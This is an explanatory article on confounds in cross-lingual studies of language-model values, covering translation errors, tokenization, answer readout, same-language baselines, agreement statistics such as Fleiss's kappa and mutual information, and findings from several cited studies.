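# Confounds in measuring whether language models hold the same values across languages

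## What a cross-lingual value comparison claims and what can distort it

People ask large language models for moral judgments and opinions in many languages, and researchers want to know whether a model takes the same stand in each. They usually write a moral dilemma or survey question in English, translate it, put every version to the model and compare the answers. Different answers may mean that the model holds different values in different languages, but they may also arise because changing the language changes other things, including the wording of the question, how well the model understands it and how software splits the text into pieces.

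*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a model's judgments of a story in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she first takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been dating for six months. The model condemns the parents when given the story in English but sides with them when given the Chinese translation.

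The model may give more weight to family loyalty in Chinese. But the translation may have made the parents sound milder than they do in English, or the model may have missed that the girlfriend is recovering. The Chinese phrase for "acted wrongly" may be harsher than the English one, which would make the model less likely to apply it. The model may also have been so close to undecided that a second run in English would have given the opposite answer too.

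The reasons models give for their verdicts help a little. In another of the stories, a homeowner tells her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her after medical debts cost them their apartment, to stop showering together. The English verdict is that she is wrong to burden guests who are under stress. The Chinese verdict is that she is not at fault, because hosts may set house rules and shared bathing is awkward in Chinese family culture. In a third story, a forum administrator deletes every controversial thread, and the Chinese verdict is that the administrator is not at fault, on the grounds that China emphasizes a clean cyberspace. This may reflect a change of values, or the model may have inferred from the language that the forum is Chinese, which the story never says. In that case the model is judging a different situation, and a person with one fixed set of values might also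 judge an administrator in Beijing and one in Boston differently.

A model shows *value inconsistency* when its answers to the same question express different values in different languages. A *confound* is something other than values that changes with the language and affects the answers. It *mimics* a value difference when it creates a false one, and *masks* one when it hides a real difference.

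Translation can make a model's values appear to differ between languages when they are the same. Suppose a model finds white lies acceptable in every language. The English question asks whether one may lie to a friend about her new haircut, but the translator picks a verb closer to "defraud". The model then answers yes in English and no in the other language.

A confound can mask a real difference in values. Suppose a model approves, in English, of a son who moves his father into a care home. In a second language it would disapprove if it could follow the story, but it can't, so it picks the first answer listed, which happens to be "acceptable". The two answers agree, and the study reports that the model is consistent. Masked differences are easier to overlook than spurious ones because researchers tend to recheck a surprising difference but rarely recheck agreement.

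### From the item to the score

An *item* is one question, dilemma or survey statement, with its answer options. It takes several steps to get from an item to a number in a results table, and each step can introduce a confound.

**Source text.** The paternity-test story is written in one language for readers who share certain assumptions, for instance about what parents owe an adult son. Those assumptions remain however well the story is translated.

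**Translation.** A translator, today usually a program, can get a word wrong, adapt too freely, or produce *translationese*, which is correct wording that shows traces of the source language. Li and colleagues asked for natural, colloquial Chinese, and in their examples YouTube becomes the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message becomes a WeChat link. These swaps look harmless. In another example, the English excerpt says a sister-in-law "lives at home", while the Chinese version says that at around sixty she is still "lying flat" there, an idiom for opting out of effort. Li and colleagues list this as an acceptable translation, but it could well change a verdict in an item about who is behaving badly.

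**Tokenization.** Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are kept whole, and other words are split into fragments or single characters. Tokenizers usually get their vocabulary from largely English text, so they tend to split words in other languages into more pieces. The average number of tokens per word is called the tokenizer's *fertility*. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) had to allow 4,000 tokens for Hindi, while 2,000 were enough for English. It dropped Arabic because replies from two of its three models broke off at the 4,000-token limit.

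**Comprehension.** The model has to work out who did what to whom. If it misses the condition ("unless she first takes a test"), it judges parents who refuse outright to help, or parents who help unconditionally.

**Reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The *input language* is the language of the item, and the *reasoning language* is the language of that written reasoning. Most studies switch both at once, so either could have caused a change in the verdict.

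**Answer.** At every step of writing, the model computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software then picks the next token according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 it draws at random using these probabilities as they are, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token. When there are only two possible answers, the difference between their logits determines their probabilities. If the logit for "wrong" is 0.2 higher than the logit for "right", the probability of "wrong" is 55%. A clumsy phrase in the translation that lowers this difference by 0.4 reduces the probability to 45%, which flips the verdict at temperature 0. If the difference starts at 3 instead, the same phrase only reduces the probability from 95% to 93%,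 and the verdict stays the same. A flipped verdict therefore shows that the more likely answer changed, but very little about how far the probabilities moved. A fall from 95% to 55% is a large change, but it doesn't flip the verdict at temperature 0.

Some studies therefore read the logits directly. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) describes how Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is", which the model had to complete with "important" or "unimportant". The score was the difference between the two words' logits. This avoids the all-or-nothing verdict, but tokenization can again distort the comparison. The probability of an answer word with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and the number of tokens varies from language to language.

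The last step is scoring, in which a person or program turns the reply into data. The combination of question form, permitted answer and scoring rule is the *readout*, and a readout that works in English may fail in other languages. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) told models to reply only "1" or "2" to dilemmas about self-driving cars. In Korean and Chinese, models often replied with Korean or Chinese characters instead. Across all the models, 38% of Arabic sessions contained an invalid reply or a prompt that the model's safety filter blocked, compared with 1% of English sessions. Khandelwal and colleagues machine-translated each reply into English before extracting the answer, which adds a second translation before scoring.

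### Two different claims

A study may claim that a model's values differ by language, or that users of different languages get different verdicts. These claims need different evidence, but papers easily shift from one to the other.

Suppose the model supported the parents in Chinese because it misread the story. Its answer is then no evidence about its values, since it never judged what the parents did. The claim about users still holds, because somebody who brings the same problem to the model in Chinese may well get the same misinformed verdict. The reason for the verdict hardly matters to a company deciding whether its chatbot is fit for Chinese speakers, but it matters a great deal when the company tries to fix the problem, because training the model to hold different values will not improve its reading comprehension.

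If the research team translated its prompts badly, both claims fail, including the one about users, because real Chinese-speaking users write their own prompts. Requiring the model to answer "1" or "2" creates the same problem, since few people ask for advice about their in-laws that way. A result supports the claim about users only if the model would behave the same way with them. For example, Vida and colleagues found that Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, blocked many of the Arabic prompts as dangerous. This is weak evidence about the model's values in Arabic, but it does support the claim about users, because an Arabic speaker who asked such a question would get the same refusal.

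A model can give different verdicts in different languages without holding different values, even when it has understood the item. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 openly downloadable models in six languages. Some of their material was untranslated and came with judgments from speakers of each language. Agreement with those speakers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The reasoning behind the verdicts varied much less across languages. In one model examined more closely, explanations that weigh consequences were the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where explanations based on duty were. (Another language model labelled the explanations, and an expert checked its labels for 40 of them.) Farid and colleagues argue that translation cannot be the main cause of the gap, which seems right for the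 untranslated items. But this doesn't rule out weak comprehension, since a model that reads Hindi poorly will also do badly on text written by Hindi speakers.

Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as care, loyalty and fairness pushed a model towards a harsh or a lenient verdict. The ranking of these considerations barely changed between language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order, but overall severity did change. A model might have the same priorities in Chinese but condemn fewer people. Whether that counts as having different values depends on how a study defines values, so the study should state its definition before it reports a result.

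### The early studies

The first multilingual studies used models much smaller than today's. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) asked whether such models impose English norms on other languages or hold more or less random beliefs in them. They compared English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. The models leaned differently by language, but the differences did not necessarily match those between human populations. The models also relied heavily on single words and handled negation poorly. Negation errors can look like differences in values, because a model that misses a "not" can return the opposite verdict with no change in its values.

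In 2024, several groups gave chat models translated dilemmas. Khandelwal and colleagues used the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test in which the respondent resolves a dilemma and then picks the four most important of twelve considerations. They translated the dilemmas with Google's translation service, had speakers of five languages check the results, and translated items back into the source language to compare them with the originals (*back-translation*). Scores for moral reasoning were clearly lower in Hindi and Swahili. Verdicts also varied among English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, where poor command of the language is a less obvious explanation. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that the differences might reflect the values of the societies concerned, but called this speculation.

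In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024), Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 four dilemmas, together with a stated moral policy such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality, and checked whether the verdict followed the policy. The verdicts mostly followed it in English and departed from it most in Hindi and Swahili. Agarwal and colleagues concede that weaker reasoning outside English could explain this, but conclude that the cause is value bias, because the size of the effect depended on the dilemma. That argument is not strong, because some stories are harder to follow than others, so comprehension also depends on the dilemma, and four dilemmas are too few to distinguish poor comprehension from value bias.

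Vida and colleagues tested models on 6,500 scenarios in ten languages from the Moral Machine, a website that had already collected millions of human answers to the same kind of dilemma. They could reuse the site's translations. The models' answers differed from those of human respondents and varied by language, but some languages lost far more data than others to invalid replies.

### Defect or local adaptation

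Even a well-established difference between languages may not be a problem. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) treat it as a defect provided the model has information about who the user is. They call a model inconsistent if its answers to the same question from the same user differ in meaning between any two languages. In their example, a British user asks a question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. The user is British in both cases, so the model has failed to use the information it had. Their test questions concern everyday culture, but the argument also applies to moral dilemmas. Li and colleagues add that people receive different verdicts without knowing it, and Vida and colleagues worry that language-dependent answers can reinforce stereotypes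 among users.

The opposite view rests on the fact that people disagree about morals, partly along cultural lines. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, compared four models in English and Chinese on statements from a debating site. They consider the differences they found normal and the absence of differences elsewhere potentially concerning, since it suggests that a model gives everyone the same cultural profile. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) likewise interprets differences between languages as adaptation to language-specific nuances. Agarwal and colleagues also want adaptable models, but they want the model to adapt to a moral stance stated by the people who use it, and to follow that stance in any language. They too count it as bias when the language overrides the stated stance.

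Much of the disagreement concerns what the language reveals about the user. If nothing else is known, a question in Korean is fair evidence that the asker lives with Korean norms. A question in English, Spanish or Arabic is much weaker evidence of the asker's norms, and once the user has said where she is from, the language adds almost no information. Consistency can't be the only aim either, because, as Resck and colleagues point out, a model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language is perfectly consistent.

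The adaptation view also makes a testable prediction, which is that answers in a language should move towards the views of the people who speak it. A difference between languages does not by itself show this. Negru and colleagues used Google Translate for their Chinese statements and had no Chinese speaker check them, so translation errors could have produced some of the differences they welcome or hidden others whose absence concerns them. *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which takes no position on whether answers should depend on language, compared ten models with human survey data in eleven languages, using translations corrected by native speakers. Naming a country's cultural perspective in the prompt brought answers closer to that country's views than switching to its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the perspective in English.

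## Measuring disagreement against a same-language baseline

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time in both English and Hindi, and a researcher asks once in each language. The chance of a yes in English and a no in Hindi is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the reverse is just as likely, so the two answers differ 32% of the time. Over a hundred such questions, the researcher would count about 32 disagreements even though language had no effect. Asking each question twice in English would produce about as many.

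The *flip rate*, the share of items whose answer changes between two conditions, therefore means little without a *same-language baseline*, which is how much the answers vary when the language stays fixed and only the sampling or trivial details of wording change. The correction subtracts this baseline from the flip rate between languages. Let a and b be the probabilities of "yes" in the two languages, with all answers drawn independently.

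- Two answers in different languages disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab.
- Two answers in the same language disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) or 2b(1 − b), and the mean of these is a + b − a² − b².
- The first quantity minus the second is a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)².

If a model choosing between two options picks the first with probability 0.8 in one language and 0.6 in another, its answers disagree across the languages 44% of the time. Answers within each language disagree 32% and 48% of the time, or 40% on average. Subtracting this average from 44% leaves 4 percentage points, or 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 difference between the two probabilities. With more than two options, the same subtraction gives half the sum of the squared differences between the option probabilities.

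| Probability of "yes" in the two languages | Flip rate between languages | Mean flip rate within a language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 44% | 40% | 0.04 |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | 41% | 29% | 0.12 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 91% | 10% | 0.81 |

The raw flip rate can be lower when the languages differ more. A model that gives an answer with probability 0.95 in one language and 0.60 in the other has a lower flip rate than a model with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, although the gap between its languages is nearly twice as large. This happens because a model that is almost certain in one language adds little noise there.

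Squaring makes small gaps look tiny, so it helps to average the squared differences over all items and take the square root, which returns the result to the scale of probabilities. Squaring also removes the direction of each difference, so a study of whether a model is stricter in Chinese should report the average signed difference too.

### How many answers, and how to draw them

Estimating the baseline takes at least two answers per item in each language. Using the shares of yeses as a and b and squaring the gap between them overestimates the true squared gap on average, because chance variation in the answers adds to it. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, ten answers per language give an expected squared gap of 0.08, twice the true value. Comparing the answers pair by pair, and never an answer with itself, avoids this bias. Ten answers are still too few for a claim about a single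 item, since the standard error of the gap is then 0.2, as large as the gap itself. With a hundred answers per language, the standard error falls to about 0.06.

At temperature 0, repeated runs give practically the same answer, so the baseline disagreement appears to be zero even when a model is so nearly undecided that a tiny shift in probability would change its answer. A study that uses temperature 0 has to measure the baseline by changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as shuffling the options or labelling them with numbers instead of letters.

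Temperature 0 can also return answers that are unusual for the model. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small models 143 questions in English, German and Czech, adapted from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. The models gave a number either immediately or after reasoning, and Libovický either used temperature 0 (*greedy decoding*) or sampled at temperature 0.7. Libovický then rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between each model's answers and the average answers of human respondents.

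This distance is 0.009 between the American and British populations and 0.069 between those of Germany and Iran. A Mistral model that reasoned first was 0.022 away from the Americans with sampling and 0.188 away with greedy decoding, so the decoding setting moved the model by more than the distance between Germany and Iran. In all eight combinations of model and prompt style, greedy answers were further from the American data than sampled ones. Libovický compared models with people, not one language with another, but a cross-language study that relies on a single greedy answer per language has the same weakness in each language it compares.

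Libovický found that the squared distance stabilizes after about 100 samples. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions of answers using the logarithm of their ratio, needed several hundred. This is probably because options the model rarely chooses strongly affect it. Most earlier studies used between one and ten samples. Libovický's literature overview lists one answer per question for Vida and colleagues' self-driving-car dilemmas and six for *LLMs and Cultural Values*. Averaging over many questions partly compensates for having so few samples, but only for conclusions about the average.

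The choice of measure also mattered. Across all the setups, the correlation between the squared distance and the divergence was only 0.47, and for the Llama model it was 0.28. The Mistral setup that came closest to the American averages gave answers to different questions that were much more strongly linked than the Americans' answers were. A model could likewise give the same average answers in two languages while combining its opinions differently in each.

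### Drift, correlation and shared information

For answers on a scale, the simplest measure is the mean absolute difference. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used it in one of the few comparisons that report a language effect and a same-language baseline in the same units. They had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees, described by details such as age, job and education. For 30 of these employees, they ran the questionnaires in both Lithuanian and English. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 scale points between the languages, about five times the 0.05-point difference between two runs of a 30-employee panel in one language. The difference between languages ranged from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok 4.1.

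The correlation between the Lithuanian and English answers was 0.889. A high correlation is good evidence that a model puts items in a similar order in both languages, but not that it gives the same answers, because a uniform shift doesn't affect correlation. If a model rated every item exactly one point higher in Lithuanian, the correlation would still be 1.

The 0.05 baseline is probably too low, since it covers only repeated sampling. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also split the questionnaire into separate requests, one per instrument, without changing the items. In the five models they tried, this moved the scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations. The units differ from those of the language comparison, so the two effects can't be ranked, but harmless-looking changes to the prompt move scores more than resampling does. The questions are about engagement and attitudes to change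 at work, so the ratio of five isn't direct evidence about moral judgments.

*Entropy* measures how widely answers spread over the options. If option i has probability p_i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

which gives 0 bits when the answer never changes and 1 bit for an even split between two options. It can't show where the spread comes from. Take a model that always says yes in four languages and always says no in four others, and a second model that tosses a coin in all eight. Both have an entropy of 1 bit over all their answers.

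*Mutual information* does distinguish these two models. It is the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy within each language, so like the corrected flip rate, it subtracts the variation that remains when the language is fixed. The first model scores 1 bit and the second scores 0. Mutual information is 0.03 bits when the yes-probabilities in the two languages are 0.8 and 0.6, and 0.14 bits when they are 0.95 and 0.6.

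Neither mutual information nor the squared gap shows that values differ. The drop from 0.95 to 0.6 could come from a model that is nearly certain in English but partly guessing in its weaker language. Guessing moves probabilities towards an even split, and that shift appears in both measures as a language effect. It helps to check whether the leading answer changed or only its margin did.

### Fixed answers and missing answers

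A model that picks "agree" for every question has a flip rate of zero and gives the same answer in every language. A study that measured value consistency by raw agreement would rank it above a model that responds to the content of the questions but sometimes changes its answer between languages.

Fleiss's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement among human raters, corrects for this. Each language takes the place of a rater:

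κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of language pairs that give the same answer, averaged over items. P_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each option's overall share of answers and adding the squares. Suppose two models both reach 84% agreement. One answers "yes" and "no" equally often, so P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.68. The other answers "yes" 90% of the time, so P_e is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.11. When every answer is identical, the formula divides zero by zero, and Resck and colleagues set the result to 0. They saw a mild form of this problem when they put example questions with consistent answers into the prompt. Raw agreement rose because models repeated one option, even though the examples used a variety of answers.

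Kappa has a weakness of its own because it depends on the mix of items. If every statement in a study were blatantly sexist, a model that rejected all of them in every language would score 0. A low kappa is informative only if the items call for a mixture of answers.

Kappa also has to be compared with a same-language baseline. Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.8 on half the items and 0.2 on the other half, in every language. Any two answers to an item then agree 68% of the time and P_e is 0.5, so kappa is only 0.36 even though language has no effect. Resck and colleagues report values from 0.31 to 0.58 for three unmodified models on questions about everyday culture. Interpreting such values requires knowing the kappa that the same model reaches over repeated runs or trivial prompt changes within one language.

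Missing answers cause a different error. Models refuse some questions and answer others in a form the scoring program can't read, and many studies drop those replies. Suppose a study has 100 items in English and Arabic, the model refuses 20 of them in Arabic, and 72 of the remaining 80 pairs agree. After dropping the refusals, the study reports 90% consistency, but only 72 of the 100 items got the same answer in both languages. The distortion is worst where failures cluster in one language, as they did in Vida and colleagues' Arabic sessions.

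Resck and colleagues propose *Singleton Fleiss's kappa*, a variant that puts each invalid reply in its own category, so it counts as a disagreement with every other language. Suppose that for one item in eight languages, six answers are "yes", one is "no" and one is a refusal. Of the 28 language pairs, 15 agree, so observed agreement is 54%. Dropping the refusal leaves 21 pairs and raises agreement to 71%. The extra categories hardly affect the agreement expected by chance, P_e. They add ε/(Nn) to it, where ε is the share of invalid replies, N the number of items and n the number of languages. With 391 items in eight languages, as in their test set, 10% invalid replies would add about 0.00003.

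The singleton rule, which puts each unreadable reply or refusal in its own category, is the right default for garbled output. But if a model declines to answer a question about abortion in all eight languages, the rule scores the item as total disagreement even though the model is behaving consistently. Giving refusals one shared category would score it as total agreement. A study of moral questions should probably count refusals separately from unreadable replies, report both rates for each language, and compute agreement under both rules to see whether the conclusion depends on how refusals are scored.

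### Polyglots or multitudes

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of how language and trivial prompt changes affect a model's answers. It contrasts the *polyglot* hypothesis, that a model gives the same answer whatever language the question is in, with the *multitude* hypothesis, that a model behaves like a collection of monolingual models, each with its own values.

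Labat and colleagues took their questions from the European Values Study, a survey whose organisers had human translators prepare each language version. They used the Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish versions, and picked the 24 questions with a five-point answer scale. They put each question in all 120 possible orders of the five answers, with letters or numbers as labels, and with nothing, a space or a new line after the prompt's final colon. That makes 120 × 2 × 3 = 720 prompts per question in each language, or 5,760 across all eight. They took the label with the highest probability as the answer instead of sampling, so all the variation comes from the prompts.

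They first gave ten of the questions to 32 openly downloadable models. Only seven were stable enough to give their most common answer to more than 40% of the prompts on average, twice what random choice among five options would give, and only these seven received the other 14 questions. All seven are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests after the initial training on raw text. Even the most stable, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer only 59% of the time, or 77% after merging "agree strongly" with "agree" and "disagree strongly" with "disagree".

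The 40% threshold could have biased the results against the multitude hypothesis. A model that was completely firm in each language, but split its answers as evenly as possible among agree, neutral and disagree across the eight languages, would reach only 37.5% and be excluded. This doesn't seem to have happened. None of the 25 excluded models had more than 0.26 bits of mutual information between language and answer on the first ten questions, so none was close to a pure multitude.

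For the seven remaining models, the table gives the average mutual information between the answer and the language, and between the answer and the option order. Raw values come first, followed by normalized values.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Language, raw (bits) | Order, raw (bits) | Language, normalized | Order, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
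| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.276 | 0.238 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.353 | 0.260 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.104 | 0.059 |

Labels and prompt endings hardly mattered, at 0.03 bits or less. Labat and colleagues conclude that language is the most informative thing to know about a prompt for all seven models. This is true of the normalized values, but on the raw values order is more informative than language for four models: Llama 70B, Qwen 32B, Qwen 14B and, barely, Llama 8B.

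The normalization divides mutual information by the average of two entropies, that of the answers and that of whatever varied:

NMI = 2 × MI / (H(answer) + H(varied feature))

Eight equally common languages have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and 120 equally common orders have an entropy of log₂ 120 = 6.9 bits. Llama 70B's answers have an average entropy of 1.49 bits on the five-point scale. The score is therefore 2 × 0.187 / 4.49 = 0.083 for language and 2 × 0.211 / 8.40 = 0.050 for order. The published values fit the five-point entropies throughout, although the heading of the published table refers to the three-point scale. Order has the larger value before dividing by the summed entropies but a much smaller score afterward, because there are more orders than languages.

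Some correction is reasonable because only 48 prompts share each order, compared with 720 for each language, and answers in such a small group will look lopsided partly by chance. By a standard approximation, chance adds up to 0.03 bits to the order figure when counting three possible answers and up to 0.06 when counting five, but less than 0.005 bits to the language figure. The order figure is at most 0.028 bits higher than the language figure, so chance could account for most or all of the difference.

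But the normalization does much more than correct for chance, and it would favour language even with unlimited prompts. For Llama 70B, language would score 0.66 if it alone determined every answer, while order would score only 0.35 if it alone did. A better correction would shuffle the order labels at random, recompute the mutual information and subtract the result. The current numbers support only the more modest conclusion that translating the question affected most of these models about as much as shuffling the options, an effect nobody would call a change of values. The exceptions are Qwen 72B and 7B, where language was clearly ahead on both measures. Among the 25 excluded models, order was ahead on both measures in 22.

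The averages hide large differences between questions. Language mattered most for four of them:

- whether one needs a job to develop one's talents fully (0.56 bits, averaged over the seven models);
- whether caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty (0.43);
- whether work should always come first, even at the cost of spare time (0.39);
- whether having children is a duty to society (0.38).

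On the first, Qwen 7B mostly agreed in three languages, mostly disagreed in three and was mostly neutral in two. On having children, Llama 70B mostly disagreed in six languages, agreed in one and was neutral in one.

On other questions, the models' answers were consistent across languages. All seven models in all eight languages mostly disagreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. They also agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and that they would give part of their income to prevent pollution, with one neutral exception on each of these two questions. The models therefore look like polyglots on some questions and multitudes on others, and Labat and colleagues do not choose between the two hypotheses.

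Entropy alone would have been misleading here, because it doesn't show how much of the variation is associated with language. The models' answers on whether claims about environmental threats are exaggerated varied almost as much as their answers on having children, with entropies of 1.34 and 1.36 bits on the three-point scale. But language accounted for only 0.20 bits on the environmental question, compared with 0.38 bits on the question about having children.

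Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may have fixed their answers on discrimination and the environment in every language, while leaving work and family open. That's plausible, but they didn't test it. Comparing each model with its base version, from before instruction training, wouldn't work as a test because the base versions' answers mostly follow the order of the options. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, order accounted for 0.93 bits and language for 0.015. The agreement could also arise because a moderate influence from language can't change an answer the model is nearly certain of. Answers to those questions would look consistent across languages even if language influenced every question equally.

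Using the survey's own translations rules out machine translation as a cause of disagreement, though human translators make mistakes too. It also introduces a difference that a fresh translation could have avoided. Five of the 24 questions name a country in the English version. One asks whether employers should give priority to British people over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The other versions come from the survey's national questionnaires and presumably name their own countries, so a model asked in Czech would be judging a preference for Czechs.

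## Translation errors and how to detect them

MMLU, a widely used collection of English exam questions, includes moral scenarios in which every answer option gives a verdict on each of two actions. In one item, the third option is "Not wrong, Wrong" and the fourth is "Not wrong, Not wrong". A Slovene version made with the translation program DeepL has "Ni napačno, ni napačno" ("Not wrong, not wrong") for both, so a model cannot answer in Slovene that only the second action is wrong. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) list the item in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, a study of faults in machine-translated tests.

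### What an error does to a value item

It is more useful to classify translation errors in value items by which part of the judgment they change than by their linguistic form. Translators usually classify errors by form, as omissions, mistranslations, grammatical slips and so on, but form is a poor guide to how much an error damages the item. An omitted word, for example, may be harmless or may reverse the question.

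Some translation errors reverse the meaning of a statement. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a maths problem where the question in English is how many girls are not in the Girl Scouts, and in German how many are. In a moral item, an error like this can easily be mistaken for a value difference. Suppose Lena's brother asks her not to tell their parents that he has left university, and she tells them. If the translation loses the "not", he asks her to tell them. A model that disapproves of betraying confidences, whatever the language, will then condemn Lena in English and approve of her in translation.

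Other errors change the strength of an obligation. Suppose a model disagrees with "Grown children should support their parents financially" in English but would agree with a faithful translation. If the translator uses a verb that means "are legally obliged to", and the model rejects this stronger claim, it disagrees in both languages and the error hides a real difference. If the model would have agreed with "should" in both languages, the same error would create a false difference.

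A translation can also change the facts in a question or story. Thellmann and colleagues found a French medical question in which a 14-year-old boy becomes a female patient ("cette patiente") partway through. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) describes a maths problem about dogs that each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese versions omitted "with spots", which lowered the share of spotted puppies from 89% to 11%, and all twelve models scored zero on both versions. In the story about the paternity test, changing "six months" to "six years" would make the parents' demand look much harsher, but there would be no score of zero to reveal the mistake.

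Sometimes the target language forces the translator to add a fact. The English word "cousin" doesn't specify the person's sex, but German has separate words for male and female cousins. In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) warn that gendered adjective endings can reveal the answer to a sentence-completion question. A value item that asks which of two characters is to blame has the same problem if the grammar of an answer fits only one of them.

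Errors in the answer options can make a model's verdict appear to change between languages when it hasn't. Suppose a model finds neither action wrong in the moral-scenarios item, in English or in Slovene. In English it always picks option 4. In Slovene options 3 and 4 are identical, so if the model chooses between them at random, it picks option 3 half the time. A study that scores by option number then records a change of verdict in half the comparisons. Subtracting the same-language baseline doesn't solve this. The flip rate is 50% between the languages, 0% within English and 50% within Slovene, so subtracting the average within-language rate of 25% still leaves 25 percentage points. A real rise from 0% to 50% in the model's probability of condemning the second action would give the same result.

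Many studies also use the same answer options for every item, so one mistranslated option affects the whole study. In a French version of an MMLU item, "Wrong" became "Faux" (false), which turns a moral question into a factual one. An answer word that is merely too harsh would make a model look more lenient on every item in that language. This could produce the shift in overall severity that Li and colleagues found.

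Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute many mismatches between questions and answers to translating them separately. They recommend giving the translator, human or machine, the question and all its options together. This makes two options less likely to end up with the same translation, and a simple program can check for any that still do.

### Measured effects on tests with right answers

The clearest measurements of how translation errors affect models come from tests with right answers, such as mathematics problems and exam questions. These tests cover what a model can solve, which is different from what it approves of.

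Thellmann and colleagues compared eight open-weight models' answers to 651 machine-translated items with their answers to the English originals. The items covered school science, mathematics and the exam subjects of MMLU. They recorded translation errors separately from source errors, which are already present in the English. For example, one science question says "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets". The German version repeats the mistake, so a reviewer who saw only the German might blame the translator.

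If a translation preserves a fault in the English source, the model at least faces the same obstacle in both languages. But if the translator corrects the fault without reporting it, the model gets a clearer question in the translation than in the English. A team that finds a fault in the English should therefore correct it there and translate again.

Thellmann and colleagues estimated the effect of each kind of fault with a logistic regression:

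Pr(correct in translation) = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_E·E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error and 0 if it doesn't, and S is defined the same way for the English source. E is 1 if the model solved the English original. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Including E helps separate failures caused by translation errors from failures on questions the model can't answer in English either.

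Thellmann and colleagues used four language models to mark translation errors. Depending on which model marked the errors, a translation error lowered the chance of a correct answer by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, or by 6.1 to 10.7 points on items that the tested model had solved in English. Source faults lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, but this effect was too uncertain to distinguish reliably from zero. Leaving source faults out of the regression hardly changed the estimate for translation errors.

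These are associations, as Thellmann and colleagues stress. A long, intricate question is harder to translate and also harder to answer in a language the model handles less well, and controlling for success in English only partly corrects for this. The drops are also differences between items with at least one error and items with none, so they don't measure the effect of a single serious mistake. Many of the marked errors were probably harmless, in which case the serious ones had a larger effect than the average.

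Peter and colleagues corrected the errors in a test instead of estimating their effect statistically. The test, MGSM, consists of 250 school maths problems professionally translated into ten languages. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French. Some French questions contained translation errors, and the scoring program misread French numbers, in which a dot separates thousands, so it took "2.000" to mean two. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy for each combination of questions and scoring.

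| Questions | Scoring | English | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Original | Improved | 97.6% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Corrected | Original | 99.6% | 88.0% | 100.0% |
| Corrected | Improved | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |

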